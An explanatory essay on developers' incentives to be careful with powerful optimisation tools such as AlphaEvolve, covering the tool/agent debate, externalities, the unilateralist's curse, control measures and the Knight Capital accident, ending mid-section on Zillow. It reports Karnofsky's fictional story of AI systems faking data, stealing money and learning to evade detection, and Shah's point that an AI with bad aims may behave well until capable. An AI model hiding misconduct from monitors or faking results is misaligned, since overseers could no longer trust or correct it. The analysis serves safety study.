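# How careful developers of powerful optimisation tools are likely to be, and how incentives shape restraint

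## What are powerful optimisation tools, and what does caution about them involve?

An optimisation tool is software that searches for the actions or designs that best meet a stated goal. Examples range from the route planner on a phone to AI systems that write and test thousands of computer programs in search of a faster one. The organisation that develops such a tool has to decide whether to build it, who may use it, and whether to withdraw it if something goes wrong. Being careful means giving up money, time or performance to make harm less likely. How careful a developer is depends largely on who bears those losses and who would be harmed if it took less care.

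### From a route planner to AlphaEvolve

Google Maps takes a destination, scores several possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it to illustrate how a very capable AI might work. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, he wrote the idea as a few lines of code that go through every available action, predict what would follow from each, score the outcome against what the user asked for, and report the best action. He thought only the prediction step was beyond the people and computers of the time. With good enough predictions, the same procedure could find a way to achieve almost any goal.

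AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs a search of this kind over computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each a candidate solution to the same problem. A large language model (an AI system that generates text and code) alters some of the better ones. An evaluator then scores the new versions, and the good ones feed the next round. The payments company Klarna ran AlphaEvolve for three weeks on the software that trains one of its models. The system went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs, and Klarna says the best one doubled the training software's throughput.

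Google is the developer here and Klarna is the operator, the party that runs the tool for its own purposes. The operator sets the goal. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) says a customer must supply a starting program and a scoring script, which can run on the customer's own machines. The retailer Coolblue wrote its scoring script to penalise forecasts that would leave it short of stock. The advertising group WPP used the system to predict which campaigns would succeed. The people who see those campaigns are third parties, who neither built the tool nor chose to use it. One organisation can be both developer and operator, as Google is when it runs AlphaEvolve on its own data centres.

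### Advice and action

Karnofsky's route planner gives the user a result but doesn't act on it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his later definition, in which a "tool" works out which action would score highest and explains this to the user, while an "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Both count as optimisation tools in the wider sense of the term. The difference between them may be very small. Tallinn objected that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next action and performs it. Karnofsky granted that this was probably, though not definitely, right, and said he worried more about a person using the advice to gain control of the world. On that view, limiting software to advice guards against it acting unattended but does little about an operator with bad aims.

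There is also a commercial incentive to build agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, keeping the overseer means giving up more potential speed.

AlphaEvolve falls in between. Google calls it an agent, and it can test thousands of candidate programs without human approval, but a person can still decide whether the winning program goes into use. The director of engineering at JetBrains, a software company, says its engineers keep control of the benchmark, the review and the release decision. Another customer could put the winning program straight into a live system.

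The speed of such searches makes caution pressing in late 2026. In May, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had found better cache replacement policies (rules for which data a computer keeps close at hand) in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. The company was describing its own product and chose the examples. They also come from problems where a program can score the answer automatically, which excludes much human work. But any Google Cloud customer has been able to run the same search since July, and doing months of expert work in days leaves less time for anyone to notice a mistake.

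### What caution costs, decision by decision

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers then at OpenAI, describes in general terms what developers give up by being cautious. Testing takes money, staff and time. Caution can also reduce performance, as when a self-driving car keeps to a lower speed, and revenue, as when a company declines to build some kinds of facial recognition. A cautious developer may also lose the advantage of being first, since an early leader may tie in customers and secure scarce hardware and researchers. The paper qualifies this last point. Followers often do better than leaders, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about what regulators will demand. If being first turns out to be worth little in AI, developers give up much less by being cautious than most people in the debate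 assume.

A developer's earliest decision is whether to train the system at all. Holding back at this stage sacrifices the most, because the developer gives up all the revenue the product would have earned and may lose researchers who leave to do the work elsewhere. It also prevents the most harm, because nobody can steal, leak or misuse a model that does not exist. A milder option is to postpone training until the developer has tests for the abilities it fears, which means a delay of months.

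A company can use a model internally as soon as it is trained. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Stix and Pistillo (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025) expect the world's most advanced systems to appear there first. When Google DeepMind first announced AlphaEvolve (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025), a scheduling rule the system had found had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and was recovering on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A company that held back such a rule for outside review would have gone without that computing capacity while it waited.

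Caution over internal use also reduces performance every day. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models write code or launch training runs. Removing those permissions slows researchers down, but it protects against an employee who turns the system to harmful ends, whether on purpose or through a badly written instruction, and against errors that spread between connected systems. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is taking these precautions. Kwon and Casper note that users, journalists and competitors can examine a released product but not an internal one.

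The next measure is restricted release, which gives access only to selected users. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud in December 2025, and general release followed seven months later. A developer that restricts access gives up revenue from customers who have to wait, and a rival may serve them first. In return, it can vet users, monitor what they do and cut off individual users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that opening access gradually also lets defenders track uptake at each step. However, companies also stage releases for ordinary commercial reasons. Google's July announcement describes the early access programme as a test across industries and gives no safety reason for it. A restricted release is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the developer says what it is waiting to find out.

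With general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the tool, so the developer can no longer vet users one at a time. Careful developers instead try to prevent misuse with refusal training, content filters, usage limits and staff who monitor the logs. These measures cost money, and the filters also block some legitimate requests.

The last precaution is withdrawal. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but it would lose revenue and the goodwill of customers who built on the model, and it would be publicly admitting that something was wrong. Switching off an optimisation tool also does not remove what it has already produced. If Google shut down AlphaEvolve, the programs it had written would keep running in customers' systems. According to Google DeepMind, one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs is already in the silicon of the company's next generation of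 AI chips.

### Steps that nobody can take back

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of release choices, from models that no outside user can access, such as Google's Flamingo, to models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that once weights are public, users can copy, modify and redistribute the model beyond the developer's view or influence. Developers can mark weights so that they can recognise a modified copy later, but this does not let them recall it.

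Some models whose weights companies release are close to the best that they keep for themselves. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on hands-on biological knowledge that could help someone do harm. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model.

A company's model weights can also leak without the company choosing to release them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats a leak as equivalent to publication in that the developer cannot shut down what others build with the files. Training a model therefore already carries some irreversible risk, and security spending is part of caution even when no release is planned.

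Ideas spread even more easily. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists three open-source frameworks of the same general kind as AlphaEvolve (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve), which other groups built after AlphaEvolve appeared and long before Google opened its own system to everyone. Even if Google closed AlphaEvolve to customers, those groups would still know how such a system works.

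Delay is valuable because a company can publish its model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published. The *Standards Profile* therefore advises developers to begin with closed or structured access, and to publish weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. This advice is sensible, but outside researchers and small firms cannot adapt or take apart a model that they can reach only through someone else's server.

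### Best for the developer, best for everyone

An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing. A developer's incentives include its own losses from an accident, such as lost sales, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. They don't include harm to strangers who cannot make the company pay. Economists call such harm an externality, and use the same word for benefits to strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a possible brake fault. The cars' buyers were at risk, but so were pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the sale.

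A safety test can be worth its price to society as a whole but not to the developer paying for it. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $400 million and everyone else $3 billion. The test is worth only $4 million to the developer (1% of $400 million), so the developer skips it, without being reckless or mistaken about the risk. Counting everyone's losses, the test is worth $34 million, more than three times its price.

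Maximum care is not best for everyone either. Google says AlphaEvolve helped cut one type of DNA sequencing error by 30%, and every month of delay to a tool like that also does harm, mostly to people outside the company.

When several parties choose at once, what matters is where their choices settle. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone, and it can be bad for all of them. Route planners supply the textbook case, Braess's paradox. Say 4,000 drivers are going from one town to another. There are two routes, and each combines a wide road that always takes 45 minutes with a narrow bridge that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. One route crosses its bridge at the start, the other at the end. The drivers split evenly and everyone arrives in 65 minutes. Then a short link opens that lets a driver cross both bridges and skip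 both wide roads. A planner that finds the best route for each driver separately sends all of them that way, each bridge now takes 40 minutes, and the trip takes 80. Yet a driver who goes back to either old route needs 85. (According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of doing something like this to their traffic.)

Developers can end up in the same position. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) imagines a company with a very good image-recognition model that it hasn't finished testing. The company fears that a competitor will reach the market first, so it releases the model and gambles that it has tested enough. If its competitors reason the same way, they all release early, even if every one of them would prefer that they all finish testing. A company that waited alone would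 lose customers without making anyone else's product safer.

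## Will developers be careful of their own accord?

The company in OpenAI's example knows that its model needs more testing but releases it anyway because it fears its competitors. Developers might still take a good deal of care if an accident would hurt them too. Karnofsky defended roughly this view in his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, which took place by phone and then by email. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined only the call.

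Karnofsky, Amodei and Tallinn were discussing the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the safety of future AI and that people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate. The institute expected someone to build an AI far more capable than any human, which would then reshape the world to suit whatever goal its programmers had given it. It thought even a small error in that goal could kill everyone. Karnofsky thought the institute had paid too little attention to what the programmers would do. Amodei doubted the whole framework. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the steps people associate with defusing it might set it off.

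### An adviser that only reports

Karnofsky's "Google Maps" tool predicts the outcome of each possible action, ranks the actions against the user's goal and reports the best one, but doesn't carry it out. In the emails he added that it would work from a fixed set of data and report the action's likely effects at different times and under different conditions. A hospital that wanted a shorter waiting list might learn that opening on Saturdays scores better than hiring two more surgeons. If the managers don't want to open on Saturdays, they can add that constraint and run the tool again.

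Karnofsky expected developers to keep to something like this, partly because almost all the software he knew already worked by making suggestions. He thought people wait until they are very confident it is safe before connecting such software to something that acts. He also saw little need for the riskier step of letting the program rewrite itself, because a program good enough to improve its own code would probably be good enough to design new medicines or weapons straight away. Karnofsky wrote to Tallinn that he might be afraid to let such a program reprogram itself if he had just switched it on, and that a week's lead over everyone else would give him time to build an unbeatable advantage without doing so. Even a greedy owner would not want the program to change beyond recognition, because he would want it to keep serving him.

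Self-interest gives developers a reason to prevent harm that would reach them, but it offers much less protection to strangers whom the tool could harm while its owner prospered.

Tallinn gave an example of the "master" program that could turn the adviser into an agent. The program repeatedly asks the adviser which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends that data. Somebody could write such a program on purpose, or a bug could have much the same effect. A careful developer therefore has to worry about everyone who can query the adviser, now or later, as well as the developer's own plans.

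Tallinn also expected developers to use an early AI to develop its successor. Software teams are always short of good programmers, and they already use each version of a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to build the next. Karnofsky partly agreed. He would bet on teams asking an early AI how to improve it and considering its suggestions, or building specialised programs that improve one part of the process in a loop. He did not expect them to give the AI an open-ended task with full permission to act in the world.

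On 25 May Tallinn argued that if several groups had such tools, each would face strong pressure to make its own more powerful, to cut the time the tool spends waiting for a human, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage, but didn't consider the point very relevant. He expected the first group to switch on such a tool to win outright, since it could quickly develop superweapons and stop everyone else. In that case the outcome depends on the character of one owner. If several groups have comparable tools for years, the least careful of them can set the level of risk for everyone, and the pressures Tallinn described have time to affect them all.

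Near the end Tallinn tried to express the disagreement as a probability. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that the first AI to match people in every area would be an adviser, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10%, and probably below 1% once he counted other evidence. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance, all three would hold only 73% of the time, and to reach 99% overall each would need about 99.7%. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position, and that one can break any prediction into as many conditions as one likes. He thought their disagreement was mostly about philosophy and guesses about how people would use such an AI, with very little of it about computer science.

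### The argument over tools and agents

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) made the case publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticising the institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He argued that as long as working out the best action is a separate step in a program, the programmer can choose which of the two to build. He thought even self-improvement could work this way, with a developer running the process for a set number of rounds and getting a new tool at the end.

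In the same essay, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AI to act on a goal it believed to be safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and learn from the results. He was hopeful because he expected developers to go in small steps and look at what happened, not because he thought they were clever enough to get things right in advance.

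He also answered people who said developers would build agents to outrace other teams. He wrote that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed. Such a programmer would not use the institute's safety theory either, because it would slow the project down, and he thought the sensible remedy was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. He treats racing as a fault of character, but the company in OpenAI's example releases early without being unusually greedy.

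Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that most software acts without asking first. A computer moves data around its memory without requesting permission, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. He argued that people notice the programs that offer suggestions because those are the ones they deal with. This description of software is hard to dispute, but it weakens Karnofsky's argument less than it seems to. Engineers understand fuel injection well, so a car that manages its own fuel is consistent with people handing over control once they are confident. Trading programs are a better example for Yudkowsky, since developers remove the human from those decisions to gain speed.

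His other objection was that advice can be dangerous too. Suppose the adviser recommends a DNA sequence, predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, and gives an explanation that no human can check. The developer might then score plans partly on how understandable people find them. But the search would then favour plans that convince people, and some of those will be bad. A developer who believes an adviser is safe because it only gives advice may take less care than the tool requires.

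### Noticing faults and fixing them

The later case for optimism depends less on how the software is built. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a version of it in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The older arguments often involve what he calls a "brain in a box", a single very capable system that appears suddenly in a world with nothing much like it. If progress is smoother, developers will meet milder versions of a fault first and have time to work on it before it can do serious damage.

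Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that threaten human survival, and researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom. He also thought the institutions that build AI would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. That estimate excludes misuse and other dangers.

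Shah's example of a fault that got attention was AI systems treating some groups of people unfairly. Once researchers noticed this, they did a great deal of work on fairness. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, since the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports part of his case, that researchers work on faults when they see them. But the systems stayed in use while they did so, which is acceptable only if the damage in the meantime is bearable. Many of the people an unfair system harms are also third parties, so the developer's own fear of extinction gives it no reason to prevent that harm. Shah said that historical case studies, or studies of how AI researchers behave, could change his mind about how they would handle problems.

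By December 2025, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) In an interview he recorded that month with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, speaking for himself and not the company, he said he still expected to see many of the problems in advance. But he granted that an AI with bad aims might behave well until it was capable enough to achieve them, so the developer's methods must keep working through a change that nobody can test beforehand. He took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because they are not yet capable enough to raise the problems that first worried him.

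Shah's team can advise against a launch but cannot stop one. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, who also co-leads the later stages of training for Gemini, the company's main model. If she agrees, she passes the recommendation up, and a senior executive can overrule it. Shah thinks it is unhealthy for a safety team to see itself as the company's adversary, and his manager's role in training Gemini gives the advice some weight. Still, the people who decide what to do about a fault are not the people who notice it, and they also have a launch date to meet.

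Companies want to release a new model as soon as they have it, so any test required before release has to be quick. Shah would often rather test at a slower pace and leave a margin of safety. If last month's model was well below the danger line and progress is reasonably smooth, this month's model is probably below it too. He makes an exception for a model's inclination to misbehave, because small changes in training can alter it a lot between versions.

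### The 2011 expectations in 2025 and 2026

Some of what Karnofsky expected has happened. He expected developers to build specialised programs to improve one part of the process in a loop, and AlphaEvolve closely fits that description. Tallinn was right that teams would use their AI as a programmer. Companies now let their own models write code and launch training runs for later models.

Karnofsky's picture of the software is now out of date. His program has separate lines for predicting, scoring and reporting, so a cautious programmer can leave out any line that acts. A large language model learns all of its behaviour together in training, and as Shah pointed out to AI Impacts in 2019, systems trained this way are not easily divided into a goal and a picture of the world. The same model can answer a question or write a command, and it acts only if another program runs the command. That other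 program is very nearly the trivial addition that Tallinn described, and companies now sell it together with the model as a product.

The expectation that people would be very confident before letting software act is harder to judge. In an interview excerpt published by Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah says that in the medium term Google DeepMind will probably rely on "control" to argue that Gemini is safe for internal use. Control means limiting the damage an AI could do even if its aims were bad, for instance by having a weaker model that the company trusts check its work. This is a serious form of care, but the developer is then confident in the checks around the system and may have little confidence in the system itself. Karnofsky seems to have had a higher standard in mind.

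He expected the first group to win outright, but that hasn't happened so far. Several companies sell systems of roughly similar ability, the situation in which Tallinn thought competitive pressure would matter.

### How a well-meaning developer can be wrong

Even a developer that wants to fix every fault has to find them first. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 uses, a developer that runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of never seeing it. If the product then has a million uses a day, the fault will appear about a thousand times daily. The optimists have small, frequent failures like this in mind, because users report them and the developer can respond.

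Other faults don't show up in tests however many the developer runs. Karnofsky himself later described how this could happen in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a story on his blog, Cold Takes. In the story, companies test their systems and respond when things go wrong. Early on, their customer service programs give false information or offensive replies, so the companies train them not to, and complaints fall. Later, more capable systems fake data to make their results look better, or steal money when told to earn it. The companies train them not to do this either, and the incidents again become rarer. But the training has penalised only the thefts that somebody detected, so it has partly taught the systems to avoid detection.

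Karnofsky draws one comparison with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who hid his drug use so well that he looked unusually clean while the sport was cracking down on drugs. He draws another with King Lear, who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they held power from how they behaved while he still held it. Thorough testing doesn't help Lear, because he can't set up in advance the situation he needs to know about.

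In the story, a manager points to a chart of falling incidents as proof that the safety work has succeeded. Suppose the manager thinks training is equally likely to have removed the fault or hidden it, and that the chance of seeing a chart like this one is 90% if the fault is gone and 80% if it is only hidden. The chart should then raise the manager's confidence that the fault is gone from 50% to about 53%. It would be far better evidence if a hidden fault were likely to leave some trace, so a developer gains more from looking for such traces than from collecting another month of data showing few incidents.

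The manager also wants the chart to be good news. People accept an argument more readily when they already want its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Karnofsky's manager says that the disaster to prevent is a competitor reaching the market first, and that he used to worry about AI defeating humanity but the safety training has gone so well. He believes what he says, and each of his statements would be reasonable in some circumstances. When a colleague reminds him that the company spent a week studying an AI that had stolen money and could not explain why it did so, he agrees that this is unfortunate and goes back to the chart. Karnofsky wrote this fictional story to help readers picture the danger, so it isn't evidence of how often real managers think like this. Shah's account of launch schedules does suggest that real managers have a reason to think this way.

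### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even developers with no such bias can collectively release too much. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), they imagine several people who could each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each honestly estimates what the step is worth. If any one of them can act alone, whoever has the highest estimate in effect decides for the group.

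The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else interested thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that releasing a certain model's weights would do slightly more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer's estimate of that value includes a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the weights if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. That happens about 16% of the time, so a lone developer holds back about 84% of the time.

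With five developers who could each release a similar model, and whose errors are independent, all five must hold back to prevent the release. The chance of that is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 42%. At least one of them releases in the other 58% of cases. In general, if *V* is the true value, *N* the number of developers and *F*(*x*) the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance of at least one release is

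1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

The chance that at least one developer releases a harmful model is 29% with two developers, almost exactly 50% with four, and 82% with ten. No developer in the example is greedy or careless, and they aren't competing. The chance rises with the number of developers because it takes only one of them to release the model.

The damage is worst when nobody can undo the step, as with published weights. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

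Developers can correct for the curse without talking to each other, if they know roughly how many of them there are. Each should assume that its own estimate is the highest, and ask what the release is then likely to be worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the resulting thresholds for a case where good and bad releases are equally common and the true values are spread as widely as the errors. A lone developer should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two developers and to 1 with four. In the example above, four developers who used that threshold would cut the chance of the harmful release from 50% to about 9%. A release truly worth +1 would still go ahead about 94% of the time, compared with almost always before.

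AI companies' errors are probably not fully independent, because their staff read the same research and use many of the same tests. If their errors were identical, five developers would behave like one, and the chance of release would fall back to 16%. The real figure presumably lies between 16% and 58%. But shared errors have a drawback too, because four other companies' agreement that a release is safe is much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same flawed test.

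*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues against the advice to conform and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. People who acted without general approval have often done a great deal of good. The mathematics also works in reverse when any one of five reviewers can veto a release. If the release is truly worth +1, honest errors will block it 58% of the time. Giving every safety officer a veto would therefore stop many good releases along with the bad ones. Before going ahead alone, a developer can reasonably find out why others with a similar model have held back, though it may not even know that they have one.

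### How companies choose their safety measures

A developer that has decided to be careful still can't take every precaution, so it must choose among them. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, describes different ways companies make this choice. In its basic model, precautions make an AI less useful, the developer will give up only so much usefulness, and it picks the precautions that add the most safety within that limit.

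Suppose a company will accept a 5% slowdown in its work. Having a second model check the first one's code slows the work by 2% and removes a third of the risk. Keeping the system off the open internet slows it by 3% and removes a fifth. A public review board slows it by the full 5% and removes a tenth. The company should choose the first two, which together remove almost half of the risk if they work independently. Anyone who wants more safety can then invent precautions that slow the work less or persuade the company to accept a bigger slowdown.

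Redwood thinks real companies will, in some circumstances, behave like a "rushed reasonable developer", which sees the risks clearly but has a competitor a year behind it and believes that letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Such a developer will adopt a precaution that takes little time or money as soon as somebody invents it. It will also put more resources into safety if its lead grows, so anything that speeds up its research could make it more careful. Redwood adds that this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires and conversations at parties.

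In the other case, which Redwood calls "limited political will", the company cares less about the danger than some of its staff do. Those staff have some influence, perhaps because they are hard to replace and might leave. The company agrees to their requests as long as the burden stays within a limit, so they ask for the precautions that do the most good.

Shah describes Google DeepMind in similar terms in the 80,000 Hours interview. He suggests that outsiders think of AI companies as "apathetic", even though they do care. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles, and a safety change can unexpectedly worsen its performance on any of them, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. He advises outsiders to bring the company a precise proposal and show that it won't make anything else worse. Redwood's work on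 control seems to have succeeded in this way. Shah told Wiblin that it was probably the most useful outside research his company had received, and singled out its distinction between trusted and untrusted models.

The simple model fails when a company takes precautions to satisfy people who judge safety differently. In the example, journalists and politicians can see a review board, but they can't see one model checking another's code. The company will therefore choose the board, and for the same 5% it will remove a tenth of the risk instead of almost half. Redwood Research thinks cases like this may well be the more important ones. Making such a company more willing to spend on safety may achieve little, since it could spend the extra money on appearances. Redwood therefore recommends asking for particular measures, and favours ones that outsiders can check and that still work when a company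 adopts them half-heartedly. It considers control better in this respect than alignment, because outsiders can test more reliably whether safeguards stop an AI from doing damage than whether the AI's aims are good.

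## Why does it matter who bears the harm?

Redwood Research assumes in its basic model that a company will give up only so much usefulness for safety. Economists who study accidents have a standard way to explain such a limit. In the survey *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005), an economist at Harvard Law School, describes someone who can spend an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Beyond that level, extra care costs more than the harm it prevents.

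Someone who has to pay for all the harm will choose that level out of self-interest, but externalities drop out of the calculation.

### The model with numbers

Suppose a company both develops and operates a tool. It buys *x* units of care at $1 million each, and the tool fails with probability e^(−*x*), where e is about 2.718. With no care, the tool is certain to fail. One unit cuts the chance of failure to 37%, two units to 14% and three to 5%. A failure costs the company *h* million dollars and third parties *H* million dollars.

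The operator looks only at its own costs, so it minimises

*x* + *h*e^(−*x*)

A little more care costs 1 per unit and reduces the operator's expected loss by *h*e^(−*x*) per unit. The operator keeps buying care until these are equal, which happens when e^(−*x*) = 1/*h*. Its choice is therefore

*x* = ln(*h*)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and it accepts a 1/*h* chance of failure. (If *h* is below 1, it buys no care.) The best choice for everyone comes from the same calculation with the total harm in place of *h*:

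*x* = ln(*h* + *H*)

Now suppose a failure costs the operator 10 and third parties 990. The table shows what the operator does if it pays for none, a tenth, or all of the third parties' harm.

| Share of others' harm the operator pays | Care | Chance of failure | Expected harm to others | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 10% | 99 | 102.3 |
| A tenth | 4.7 | 0.9% | 9.1 | 13.9 |
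| All (best for everyone) | 6.9 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 7.9 |

Left to itself, the operator accepts a 10% chance of failure where 0.1% would be best overall. Taking the best level of care would leave it about $3.6 million worse off and save other people about $98 million. The operator accepts 1 + *H*/*h* times the best chance of failure, where *H* is the harm to others and *h* is the harm to the operator, so the multiple depends only on how the harm is divided. It is two if others lose as much as the operator does, and a hundred in this example. The exact figures depend on the curve e^(−*x*), which makes the arithmetic easy but isn't meant to be realistic. A different curve would change the size of the gap, but an operator that ignores harm to others would still have no reason to take more care than is best for everyone.

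When *H* = 0, the two choices are the same. The operator still has a 10% chance of failing. That is the right level because reducing it further would cost more than it saved, so a failure doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

Shavell considers how often people do the risky thing as well as how carefully they do it. In the example, each run of the tool costs the operator $2.3 million in care and $1 million in expected loss, or $3.3 million in total. The operator will therefore take on a job worth $5 million, though even with the best precautions the job would cost everyone combined $7.9 million. An operator that ignores harm to strangers takes too little care on each run and also runs the tool too often.

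Developers do care about strangers, and *h* can include that concern. Askell and colleagues regard a company driven only by profit as a worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. But concern for strangers has to be very strong to close a gap of this size. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), whose main author is Katja Grace, gives the example of someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it is dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Calling off the project would badly damage their career, and they value humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as the career. If the damage amounts to a tenth of the career's value to them, they will deploy. Rohin Shah rightly points out that extinction would be as bad for developers as for everyone else,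 but each developer's own life is a very small part of the total loss.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Two companies that lost a lot of money using software they had built for themselves come fairly close to the case where *H* is zero.

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split large orders into smaller ones and sent them wherever it could find someone to trade with. The fullest account of what went wrong is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

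In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted the shares it had traded, and nobody had tested the function since. Without that count, Power Peg would not stop sending orders.

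A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would block further orders. Engineers tried to fix this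 by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg there too.

Knight lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the loss had nearly bankrupted the firm. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

The harm to others was much harder to see. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Much of what Knight lost presumably went to whoever was on the other side of its trades, so the accident may well have cost the firm more than it cost society.

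Knight had a strong incentive to prevent this. The SEC concluded that a double-check of the servers could have averted it, and an hour of a second technician's time costs almost nothing compared with $460 million. In the model, an operator facing a loss that size would pay for the check.

### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow runs a popular American property website. In 2018 it began using its own price forecasts to buy homes, which it then repaired and resold. It had to offer enough to beat other buyers without losing money on the resale, so each forecast had to stay accurate until it sold the house.

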